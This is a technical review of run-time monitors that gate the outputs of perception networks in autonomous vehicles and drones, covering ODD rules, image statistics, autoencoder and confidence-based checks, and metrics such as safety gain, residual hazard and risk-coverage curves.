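# Input validity checks as run-time monitors for neural network perception, and whether they predict accurate outputs

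## What an input validity check is and how its value is measured

An input validity check is a test that an automated system runs on each image it receives to decide whether the image is one its neural network can handle. The system uses the network's output only if the image passes. Otherwise, it falls back on another action, such as taking a new image, slowing down, stopping or calling a human. Researchers have built such checks for cars, drones and landing aircraft. The checks are one kind of run-time monitor, a component that observes a network in operation and can reject its output.

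A perception network uses raw sensor data to estimate facts about the world, such as where the pedestrians are in a street scene or how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. Once trained on labelled examples, it computes an output for any array of pixels of the right size, even an image for which no sensible output exists. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of the pictures, the network gave one of the digits a probability between 0.95 and 1, although no digit was a correct answer.

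During development, engineers catch such errors by comparing outputs with labels, but in operation there are no labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that this makes perception different from most run-time verification, where a monitor can read the system's state and test directly whether a property holds. A perception monitor has only indirect evidence from a second sensor, the laws of physics, the previous frame, or the network's own internal activity. A check is therefore a prediction about whether the network will be right, and it can err by rejecting an input the network would handle correctly or by accepting one it would get wrong.

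Systems respond to a failed check in different ways. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, assumed that a taxiing aircraft's system reads the camera again until an image passes, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most research on monitors stops at raising a flag and does not examine the fallback. The usual defaults are a handover to a human driver, which can be dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, and emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a highway. A car travelling at 108 km/h with a camera running at ten frames per second covers three metres between frames, so a monitor that needs several frames to detect an error may detect it too late for braking to help.

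Designers who add a check rely on the hypothesis that the network is more likely to be right on inputs that pass, and that the system is therefore safer. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this hypothesis explicitly. The safety claim assumes that the fallback is less dangerous than the errors it replaces, and that the errors the check catches would have done harm. These assumptions can fail, so a check could pass only inputs on which the network is more accurate and still make a vehicle more dangerous to passengers or pedestrians.

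### Three regions of input space

"Within the network's competence" can mean at least three things, and much confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The European aviation safety agency EASA includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in its definition. People write the ODD down in advance, as a specification. The in-distribution region contains the images that come from the same statistical distribution as the training data, and everything else is out-of-distribution (OOD). The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular network is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it as

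D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where f(x) is the network's output on image x and Ω(x) is the correct answer. Retrain the network and its scope changes, even if the specification and the training data stay the same.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw the in-distribution region inside the ODD because, they argue, developers normally gather training data to represent the ODD. They draw the model scope partly inside and partly outside the in-distribution region. They acknowledge that this picture is simplified. When they compared a public training set of 12,212 synthetic runway images with the ODD they had specified for a landing system, only 7,868 of the images (64%) fell inside the ODD.

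For gating (releasing or withholding an output based on a check), the most important mismatch is between whether an input is familiar and whether the output is correct. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They brightened the test images by increasing amounts, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At the strongest setting, the network still labelled one badly overexposed cat correctly. It also misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same test set, which researchers routinely treat as in-distribution. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would therefore withhold the correct label for the cat and release the wrong label for the frog.

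It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. At the mildest brightening, the network still gets four in five images right, and whether to call those images OOD is subjective. The model scope is unambiguous, and it is the region a designer cares about, but nobody can compute it for an unlabelled image. The ODD and the training distribution serve as stand-ins because a machine can check an image against them without a label. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can also verify and certify rules that test the ODD.

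### Where a check can look

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, sort monitors by whether their evidence comes from the input, the network's internal activations, or the output. They reserve the term "input validation" for monitors that read the same input as the perception system. Other researchers use it more broadly. Dissector, a tool that compares a network's interpretation of an image across its layers, was also presented as input validation. The broader usage makes sense because the question is whether the network can handle the input, wherever the evidence comes from.

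A check on the image and the conditions in which it was taken might measure brightness or blur, or use a position sensor to establish whether an aircraft is within its approach path. It can run before the network does and needs no access to the network's internals. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the traditional image-processing versions are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting subtler changes in what the image contains. Two networks trained on the same data can learn different features and fail on different images, but a check that doesn't use the network gives the same result for both.

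Internal activations do carry that information, but using them is difficult in practice. An engineer has to choose which layers to monitor and how to summarise thousands of values, different choices work best on different datasets, and the field has no settled guidance. Dario and colleagues also observe that when activations look abnormal, one cannot be sure whether the image was strange or the network misread an ordinary one. That distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to withhold wrong outputs, but it does matter to someone trying to show that a system stays within its specified conditions.

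Checking the network's output takes the least work. A check can put a threshold on the network's confidence, or test whether a detected object appears and disappears between frames. But the output holds less detail than the layers before it, and the clothing pictures show that confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar input. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) surveyed monitors at all these positions and concluded that no single monitor covers every risk.

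### Counting passes and errors

To find out whether a check works, an evaluator runs it on labelled images, where the right answers are available after all. Each image then falls into one of four cells, a partition that Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, use as the basis for their measures. Take an invented test of 1,000 images:

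| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Check fails | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The network is right on 95% of the images that pass (760 of 800) and on 70% of those that fail (140 of 200). These figures have to fit together with its accuracy over all images:

overall accuracy = pass rate × accuracy among passes + (1 − pass rate) × accuracy among failures

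Here that is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. The check has not corrected a single output. It has sorted the same 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones into two piles, and the improvement in one pile comes entirely from the poor quality of the other. Rearranging the identity makes this exact:

accuracy among passes − overall accuracy = (1 − pass rate) × (accuracy among passes − accuracy among failures)

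In the example, 0.05 = 0.2 × 0.25. A check that fails only 2% of images therefore cannot raise accuracy by more than two percentage points, even if the network is wrong on all of them. High accuracy among passes also means little by itself. If the network scores 95% on both the images that pass and those that fail, the check's result gives no information about whether an output is accurate.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

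*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three useful measures of the benefits and drawbacks of gating. In their general form, they are based on the consequences of the network's outputs. Each state of the world has a safety reward, which is low if a car has hit someone, and a mission reward, which is low if the car is standing still. An output's safety return is the sum of the safety rewards that follow from it, and its mission return is the sum of the mission rewards. Safety gain is the average safety return with the monitor minus the average without it. Residual hazard is the average safety return of a perfect network minus that of the monitored network. Availability cost is the average mission return lost by adding the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored network,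 so for a given network, any increase in safety gain reduces residual hazard by the same amount.

Nobody can compute every future that follows from an image, so evaluators approximate. The simplest approximation treats all errors as equally bad and all needless rejections as equally costly. The three quantities then become shares of all the images in the test:

- safety gain: the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output (60 of 1,000, or 0.06);
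- residual hazard: the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output (40 of 1,000, or 0.04);
- availability cost: the network is right and the monitor rejects the output (140 of 1,000, or 0.14).

The check catches 60% of the errors and rejects 15.6% of the correct outputs.

Suppose the check instead rejected 200 of the 1,000 images at random. On average, it would reject 20 of the 100 errors and 180 of the 900 correct outputs. The table compares this random check with the original check and with rejecting every image.

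| | No check | Example check | Random rejection of 200 | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among passes | 90% | 95% | 90% | undefined |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Residual hazard | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The lottery has cut the residual hazard by a fifth without using any information about the images. Any mechanism that rejects outputs will show a positive safety gain on this definition, because some of the outputs it rejects were wrong. The fair comparison is with random rejection at the same rate, whose expected safety gain is the rejection rate times the network's error rate. Only the gain above that figure (0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 in the example) reflects an ability to recognise errors.

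Condessa and colleagues express this comparison as rejection quality, which is the ratio of wrong to right outputs among rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio among all inputs. Random rejection scores about 1. The example check scores (60/140) ÷ (100/900), or about 3.9. Condessa and colleagues also assign a penalty of 1 to each released error and a smaller penalty ρ to each rejection. The example check removes 60 errors but makes 200 rejections, so it lowers the total penalty when ρ is below 0.3. Rejecting 200 images at random removes about 20 errors, so it lowers the total only when ρ is below 0.1, and at that point rejecting every image would lower it too.

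Comparing a monitor with random rejection can change how a published result looks. To illustrate their metrics, Guerin and colleagues fitted two simple monitors to a small CIFAR-10 classifier and tested them on a set of images, some with altered brightness. The monitor that used the classifier's internal features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. Adding the safety gain to the residual hazard gives the classifier's error rate, 32.5%, and adding it to the availability cost gives the share of images the monitor rejected, 22.8%. Random rejection at that rate would have produced a safety gain of 0.228 × 0.325, which is also 0.074. The other monitor used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. Its safety gain was 0.184, but it rejected 48.8% of the images, and random rejection at that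 rate would have reached about 0.158. Guerin and colleagues chose these monitors to demonstrate an evaluation method and did not claim they were good. Still, a reader who saw only the first monitor's safety gain would have credited it with an ability it did not show.

The simple version of the metrics is also based on the assumption that every error is equally serious. For a system that reads road signs, mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit is more serious than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit. Guerin and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter by scoring the same monitors twice, once on errors and once on outcomes.

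Their driving example used a simulated car, a pedestrian detector, and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles. A monitor triggered emergency braking when image contrast dropped too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Over 53 runs with different image faults, the monitor did well when scored on errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060, and an availability cost of 0.065. The safety gain was three times that of random rejection at the same rate. The results were much less favorable when scored on accidents. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of those collisions, but the availability cost rose to 0.80 because braking ended the run, so a single early false alarm forfeited all the driving that would have followed.

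In a second example, a drone had to find a site for an emergency landing, and the monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe candidate sites. But when the team scored the site the drone finally chose, the monitor had removed only about a third of the hazard (0.108 out of 0.320). A count of caught errors leaves out the danger that rejecting a good site can create when no other good site is in view. Such a count can support the accuracy half of the hypothesis while the safety half is in some doubt.

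The share-of-images version is still commonly used because it needs only labels. Dario and colleagues use it for runway detection, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a driving monitor on the same three quantities.

### Measures that do not depend on one threshold

Many checks compute a score, and an engineer picks the threshold at which an image fails. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good outputs. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers most often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC can also be computed for a pass-or-fail check by counting ties as half, which gives 0.72 for the example and 0.5 for the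 lottery.

What an AUROC measures depends on which cases count as positive. In much of the literature, the positives are OOD images, so the AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For gating, the positives should be wrong outputs. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images well may not detect errors well. Guerin and colleagues concluded that the auto-encoder's features were the better of their two sets at detecting altered images, but the monitor using those features detected errors only slightly better than random rejection.

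Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AUROC, even with errors as the positives, does not measure how often the network errs. A score could have an AUROC of 0.8 whether the network is wrong on one image in a thousand or one in three.

The risk-coverage curve keeps that information. It plots selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, against coverage, which is the share of inputs accepted (the pass rate), for every possible threshold. In the example, having no check gives a coverage of 1 and a risk of 10%, and adding the check gives a coverage of 0.8 and a risk of 5%. Random rejection gives a flat line at 10%. With a perfect score, the check would reject only the 100 errors, giving a risk of zero at a coverage of 0.9. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019)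 proves that, for two networks of equal accuracy, one is better everywhere on the risk-coverage curve exactly when it is better everywhere on the ROC curve, the plot from which AUROC is calculated.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. Traub and colleagues argue against this because a few errors with high scores dominate the area. Such errors stay among the accepted inputs at almost every threshold, and at low coverage the number of errors is divided by a very small number of accepted inputs. Traub and colleagues instead prefer the share of all inputs that are accepted but produce wrong outputs, which they call generalized risk. This is the residual hazard (0.04 in the example), and averaging it over all coverages gives the average risk of an undetected failure.

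### Bad conditions and bad images

When computed over a mixed set of images, none of these measures shows whether a check is capable of between-condition prediction, within-condition prediction, or both. Between-condition prediction means telling conditions in which the network does badly, such as heavy fog, from those in which it does well. Within-condition prediction means telling wrong outputs from right ones among images taken in the same condition.

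Guérin and colleagues encountered this distinction when they looked for an unambiguous definition of OOD. The best candidate they found was to call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on that set falls below a chosen threshold. This definition applies to the set as a whole, so it doesn't identify which images the network got wrong.

Suppose that the 1,000 images in the example consist of 800 from clear days, with 40 errors, and 200 from fog, with 60 errors. A check that only detects fog reproduces every figure in the table, with 95% accuracy among passes, a safety gain of 0.06, and an AUROC of 0.72. It clearly outperforms the lottery. Yet it passes all 40 clear-day errors and withholds all 140 correct outputs in fog. In a week without fog, it would pass every image and catch no errors.

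## Checks that look only at the image and its circumstances

Checks that do not use the perception network vary widely in how much computation they need. The simplest make a few comparisons per frame. The most elaborate is a second neural network that can take longer to run than the perception network.

### Rules about position, weather and time

An operational design domain (ODD) rule compares sensor readings with written limits. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes such rules for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera. The system treats the network's output as trustworthy only if the aircraft is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flies no faster than 10 m/s, keeps the camera within 10 degrees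 of vertical and stays inside a permitted area.

Height is limited because it determines how many pixels a person covers, speed because it causes motion blur, and tilt because it changes a person's outline. The permitted area keeps the background to a plain airfield, without the trees, cars and houses that would make the task harder. The team set the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement.

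The rules take almost no computation to run, but they depend on other equipment being accurate. Satellite positioning, for instance, gives height relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software has to subtract the terrain height on a stored map before it can test the altitude limit.

Torens and colleagues tested the rules on twelve drone flights over mannequins. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Over the whole sample, the network had a precision of 0.74 (the share of its detections that were right) and a recall of 0.51 (the share of mannequins it found). On the images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

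This is good evidence that the rules predict differences in accuracy between conditions. However, the size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the team included, and an aircraft that rarely leaves its ODD would gain much less. Inside the limits, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the rules pass all of those images.

A written ODD can also include conditions that the check cannot test. Dario and colleagues specified that their runway detector should operate in clear daylight, without fog or rain, with an unobstructed view of the runway, and within an approach cone (between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the aircraft's attitude). Their dataset had no weather records, so their monitor tested only the cone.

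One way to fill such gaps is to read the conditions from the camera. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which can answer written questions about pictures, could work as "ODD sensors" for cars. They collected ten images for each of 232 road signs, markings, weather conditions and other features. Because they gave each image only one label, they could measure on this set how often a model recognised the labelled condition, but not how often it reported conditions that were absent. Such false reports matter because each one could stop a car that was driving normally. A vision-language model is also a large neural network itself, so using one gives up much of the simplicity that makes ODD rules attractive.

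### Statistics of the image

On their last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it met the limits on height, speed and angle while taking blurred pictures. To catch faults like this, the team computed four numbers from each image, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- brightness: the average grey value, divided by 255;
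- saturation: the average strength of colour, also divided by 255;
- entropy: H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8;
- edges: the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness.

Very low or high brightness suggests a badly exposed image. Low saturation can indicate haze, low entropy indicates poor contrast, and a lack of edges indicates blur.

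The team computed these numbers for every training image and fitted a beta distribution to each property. A beta distribution is a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters that set its shape. The engineer then chooses a quantile as the cut-off, and the check rejects an image if any property falls beyond it. At run time, the check makes a few passes over the pixels.

If the engineer cuts off 1% in each tail, an ordinary image has a 98% chance of passing the test on any one property. If the four properties were independent, it would pass all four with probability 0.98⁴ = 0.922, and the check would reject 7.8% of ordinary images. The network may well be right on most of those, in which case rejecting them mainly reduces availability.

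The properties are unlikely to be independent. A very dark image tends to have low entropy and few edges, so it fails several tests at once. The check would reject only 2% of ordinary images if the same images failed all four tests, and 8% if no image failed more than one. Dependence can therefore make the rejection rate much lower than 7.8%, but only slightly higher.

This range assumes that the curves fit well and that new images resemble the training images. Dario and colleagues' version of the check rejected about 19% of ordinary test images, which showed runways that were not in the training set. Loosening the cut-offs would reduce these rejections, but to reject only 1% of ordinary images under independence, the engineer would have to cut each tail at about 0.13%. In a training set of 6,400 images, about eight would lie beyond each cut-off, so its position would depend mostly on the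 assumed shape of the curve.

Separate tests also miss odd combinations. Torens and colleagues address this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the average while allowing for correlations:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x holds the image's four values, μ holds their averages and Σ is their covariance matrix. Take just entropy and edges, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.5. An image 1.5 above on entropy and 1.5 below on edges has a distance of about 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. The engineer now has a single cut-off to set, and with it a single trade between the network's accuracy on accepted images and the share of images rejected.

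In the tape test, brightness, saturation and entropy were similar with and without tape. The edge measure separated the two groups completely. Its highest value with tape was 0.01, and its lowest value on the comparison flights inside the ODD was 0.1. Torens and colleagues compared the images here and not the detections, so the result shows that the check can find this one severe fault but not how many detection errors it would prevent.

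These statistics carry very little information about what is in the picture. Shuffling an image's pixels at random would leave its brightness, saturation and entropy unchanged. A person who covers 30 by 30 pixels takes up 0.07% of a 1280 by 960 image, so adding or removing them would barely change any of the four statistics. An image of an unusual object, or of a person in an unusual position, can therefore easily pass the check.

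### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the perception network. They expect it to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they measure unfamiliarity by the rebuilding error, usually the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images.

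Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this idea to build a detector for video. They used a variational autoencoder, which produces a probability distribution over codes instead of one code. For each frame, the detector draws several codes, rebuilds the image from each, and measures the squared difference between each rebuilt image and the original.

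The detector then converts each error into a conformal p-value, which is the share of images in a calibration set (a separate set of ordinary images) whose errors are at least as large. If 20 of 2,040 calibration images have errors that large, the p-value is about 0.01. This step controls false alarms. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its p-value should fall below 0.01 only about 1% of the time, however poor the autoencoder is. The guarantee doesn't cover unusual images that the detector fails to flag, or whether the perception network's output is correct.

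One small p-value could be bad luck, so the detector combines the p-values p₁ to p_N from a single frame:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.

M grows large only when many p-values are small. If ε is 0.5, for example, each p-value contributes a factor of 0.5/√p. Ten p-values of 0.01 then contribute a factor of 5 each, for a product of almost ten million, while ten p-values of 0.5 give a product of about 0.03. The integral averages such products over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so there is no need to choose one.

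Finally, the detector keeps a running sum over frames:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Subtracting δ keeps S near zero during ordinary driving. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, for example, a steady log M of 20 adds 14 to S per frame and triggers an alarm after twelve frames, while a single odd frame has little effect.

Cai and Koutsoukos treat the p-values from one frame as independent, but they all come from comparisons with the same original image. If the autoencoder rebuilds an ordinary object badly, the p-values will probably all be small together. Something like this happened in one of their ordinary runs, when M rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild accurately. In practice, the false-alarm rate depends more on the choice of δ and τ than on the conformal guarantee.

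Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector in a driving simulator, on a car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle. The perception network estimated the distance to the vehicle. Its training images had rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100, and 92 of the 200 test runs went above 20. With ten rebuilt versions per frame and the settings above, the detector raised an alarm in all 92 and in none of the other 108. The average delay was 18.65 frames, or 0.93 seconds. At its initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the car travels 23 to 26 metres in that time.

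These numbers measure how well the detector recognised rain settings above 20. An alarm counted as correct whenever the setting had passed 20, whether or not the distance estimate was wrong. The perception network does get worse in heavy rain. Its average error was about half a metre on ordinary test images, and in one rainy run the error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulated drives in which black lines painted on the road were meant to mislead a self-driving network. The detector raised an alarm in all 105, but only 69 ended in a crash. The alarms correctly flagged the road as unusual, but within this set of drives they could not help predict which cars would crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to identify which unfamiliar inputs cause large errors.

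The method is also slow. The braking system's perception network took about 4 milliseconds per frame, while the detector took 19 milliseconds with five rebuilt versions, 37 with ten and 75 with twenty. Frames arrived every 50 milliseconds, so the detector could not keep up when it used twenty, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe these times as much smaller than the interval between frames. They also tested a faster design, a network that maps every training image close to a central point and measures how far a new image lands from it. It took about 2 milliseconds and detected rain about as well.

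A more basic problem with rebuilding error is that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs that are far from anything in its training data, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves. A linear autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an input by projecting it onto a flat surface through the training data. The rebuilding error is the distance from the input to that surface, so any point on the surface has zero error, however far it is from the training data.

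An autoencoder can rebuild an image far from its training data more accurately than one much closer to it. Suppose a camera has only two pixels, and in every training image they are equal and lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The autoencoder learns to store their average and rebuild both pixels from it. It rebuilds a completely overexposed image, (1, 1), perfectly, so that image passes. It rebuilds (0.4, 0.6), which is much closer to the training data, as (0.5, 0.5), so that image looks more suspicious.

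The proof covers linear autoencoders and a simple non-linear case, and Bouman and Heskes use experiments to argue that more realistic networks behave similarly. Real pixels have a limited range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training images, but the two-pixel camera shows that an autoencoder can rebuild an unfamiliar image well even within that range. Researchers have also suggested that unfamiliar images share enough low-level features with familiar ones for an autoencoder to rebuild them well.

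Checks also make the opposite error. Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that variational autoencoders struggle to reproduce fine detail, and that this detail may not affect the perception network's output. A check can therefore reject an image because of texture that the network would have ignored.

### Blur, dirt and sensor faults

Some checks test for a particular defect, whether or not the image is familiar. Ferreira and colleagues list sensor faults, such as stuck or shifted pixels and random noise, which engineers can handle by adjusting the sensor or switching to a backup.

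Dirt is a common problem for the surround-view cameras on the outside of cars. *SoilingNet* (2019) describes a detector for mud and water on the lens and three uses for its output: starting a cleaning system, reducing confidence in the perception algorithms, and helping software to restore the image. Cleaning is an unusually good fallback because it removes the cause of the problem. A false alarm also does little harm, since the car only sprays a clean lens. Switching off every algorithm whenever dirt is detected would be far more disruptive, and often unnecessary, because other parts of the image may still be clear.

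For that reason it helps to know where the dirt is. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile is dirty, which takes less computation than labelling every pixel. It also helps to check for glare region by region. If a patch of glare covers 5% of an image and raises the brightness there from 0.5 to 1, the image's average brightness rises by only 0.025, which a check on overall brightness would probably miss.

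Blur is hard to measure because a sharp picture of a smooth surface also has few edges. A limit that works over a textured airfield might reject good images over snow. Even when a check correctly finds blur or dirt, it doesn't establish whether the network's output will be inaccurate. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) presents dirt detection as a complement to networks trained to tolerate dirt, but the better that training works, the more usable outputs a strict dirt check will withhold. None of these checks will catch errors on clean, sharp images. Medicine uses similar quality checks for photographs of the retina.

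### Independence from the network

Engineers have good reasons to keep a check separate from the network. Ferreira and colleagues regard simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes high reliability possible. A team can test every branch of an altitude rule, which nobody can do for a network with millions of parameters. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe online monitoring as a pattern safety engineers already know well, although they had to adapt it to AI. The approach also fits guidance from the regulator EASA, which, as Torens and colleagues quote it, calls for systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within specified limits, in both range and distribution.

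Because the check is separate from the network, a bug in the network's training has no effect on a rule about camera tilt, and the rule still works after engineers replace the network. When the aircraft breaks a limit, the monitor can show the pilot exactly which one.

A check that is separate from the network can still fail along with it. Torens and colleagues ran the detector and its monitors on the same onboard computer, and their test did not include the independent hardware that certification would require. Checks based on image statistics or autoencoders usually define a normal image using the network's own training data. If that data contains many wrongly labelled images of one kind, the network will learn the wrong answer for them and the check will accept them as normal. Cai and Koutsoukos call for research into whether an attack could be designed to fool both the driving network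 and the detector that checks its inputs.

The strongest argument against making a check independent of the network is that the right decision depends on the network. Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of images, but on 10% of images exactly one of them is right. On each of those images, a check that gives the same result for both either withholds a correct output from one network or releases a wrong output from the other. Its error rates for the two networks therefore add up to at least 10%, so for at least one network it makes the wrong decision on 5% or more of all images. A better camera, better statistics or a better autoencoder cannot lower that minimum. Dario and colleagues make a practical version of this argument about their own image-statistic check, which can reject images that the network handles well because it takes no account of how robust the network is.

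Some designs avoid this by giving up part of the monitor's separation from the network. Koutsoukos multiplies the rebuilding error by a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image supported the network's output, so that errors in irrelevant detail count for less. This requires access to the network on every frame. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes learning the ODD from counterexamples instead of writing it down in advance. The resulting monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which its network is safe to use. It needs no access to the network's internals, but because it learns from one system's behaviour, engineers would have reason to recheck it whenever they change the network.

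## Checks that look at how the network responds to the image

A check that uses the network's own response can account for which images that network handles well, but engineers need access to the network's scores or internal activations, and they usually have to refit the check when they retrain the network. Researchers developed the main families of these checks between about 2017 and 2021, mostly on small images of digits, clothes, animals and traffic signs, with networks that are tiny by current standards.

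### Confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for every class. The softmax function turns the scores s₁ to s_C into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

The network's answer is the class with the largest p, and people commonly treat that p as the network's confidence. The simplest check rejects an image if the confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.9. It needs no training and almost no computation, so researchers use it as the baseline for more elaborate checks.

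Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 94%, and so do scores of 0, −3 and −4, because only the differences between scores matter. An image that matches no class well can therefore get a high confidence if one class scores well above the others. Scaling the scores also changes the confidence, because it changes the differences. Doubling 5, 2 and 1 to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 99.7% without changing the order of the classes.

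Errors on familiar kinds of image can also have high confidence. In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-16 network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and found that 63% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 80%. A threshold of 0.8 would have let all of those through. A stricter threshold might still work if most correct answers score above it. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used 0.9 and 0.99 because their networks tended to give extreme probabilities even to pictures of classes missing from the training data.

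Another remedy is to divide every score by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 3, the scores 5, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 61% instead of 94%. Cheng and colleagues did this to the digit classifier that had labelled clothing pictures with near certainty. A threshold of 0.6 then removed a large part of the clothing pictures while the classifier kept its performance on digits. Changing the temperature has the same effect as moving the threshold when there are only two classes, but with more classes it can also change which of two images gets the higher confidence, because the scores of the lower-scoring classes count for more.

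### Distance from the training features

A distance check records the activations z at one of the layers before the last and measures how far they lie from the activations of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, the same formula that engineers apply to brightness and contrast, now computed separately for each class c:

d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average activation vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The check rejects the image if the smallest d_c exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues introduced this check in 2018 to detect out-of-distribution images and adversarial images (those altered slightly to make the network fail).

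The cut-off must depend on the number of neurons. If the activations of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, the average d² of an ordinary image equals the number of neurons, so a value of 40 is typical in a layer of 40. The covariance matrix also grows quickly, from 820 separate entries for 40 neurons to 500,500 for 1,000, and engineers have to estimate all of them from the training images.

Even if the Gaussian assumption holds exactly, an image's distance from the class averages can fail to predict whether the network classifies it correctly. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose output averages −2 for images of cats and +2 for images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An image that produces an output of 0 is two standard deviations from each average, so it passes a cut-off of three, although that output is equally likely for a cat and a dog. An image that produces +6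 is four standard deviations from the nearest average and fails the check, although that output is far more likely for a dog than for a cat.

### Stored patterns and boxes

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, preferred not to assume a distribution and instead recorded which responses had occurred in training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used the fact that many networks apply max(0, x) to each neuron. A neuron is "on" if its output is above zero and "off" otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each image into a string of 40 ones and zeros.

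After training, their monitor stores the strings of all correctly classified training images, in a separate set for each class. At run time, it looks up the set for the class the network predicted. The image passes if its string differs from some stored string in at most γ places, i.e. if their Hamming distance is at most γ. For example, if the set holds only 001 and γ = 1, the strings 001, 101, 011 and 000 pass.

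A binary decision diagram, a compact data structure, keeps the lookup fast, but in practice it handles only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the team monitored only the neurons that most strongly influence the predicted class.

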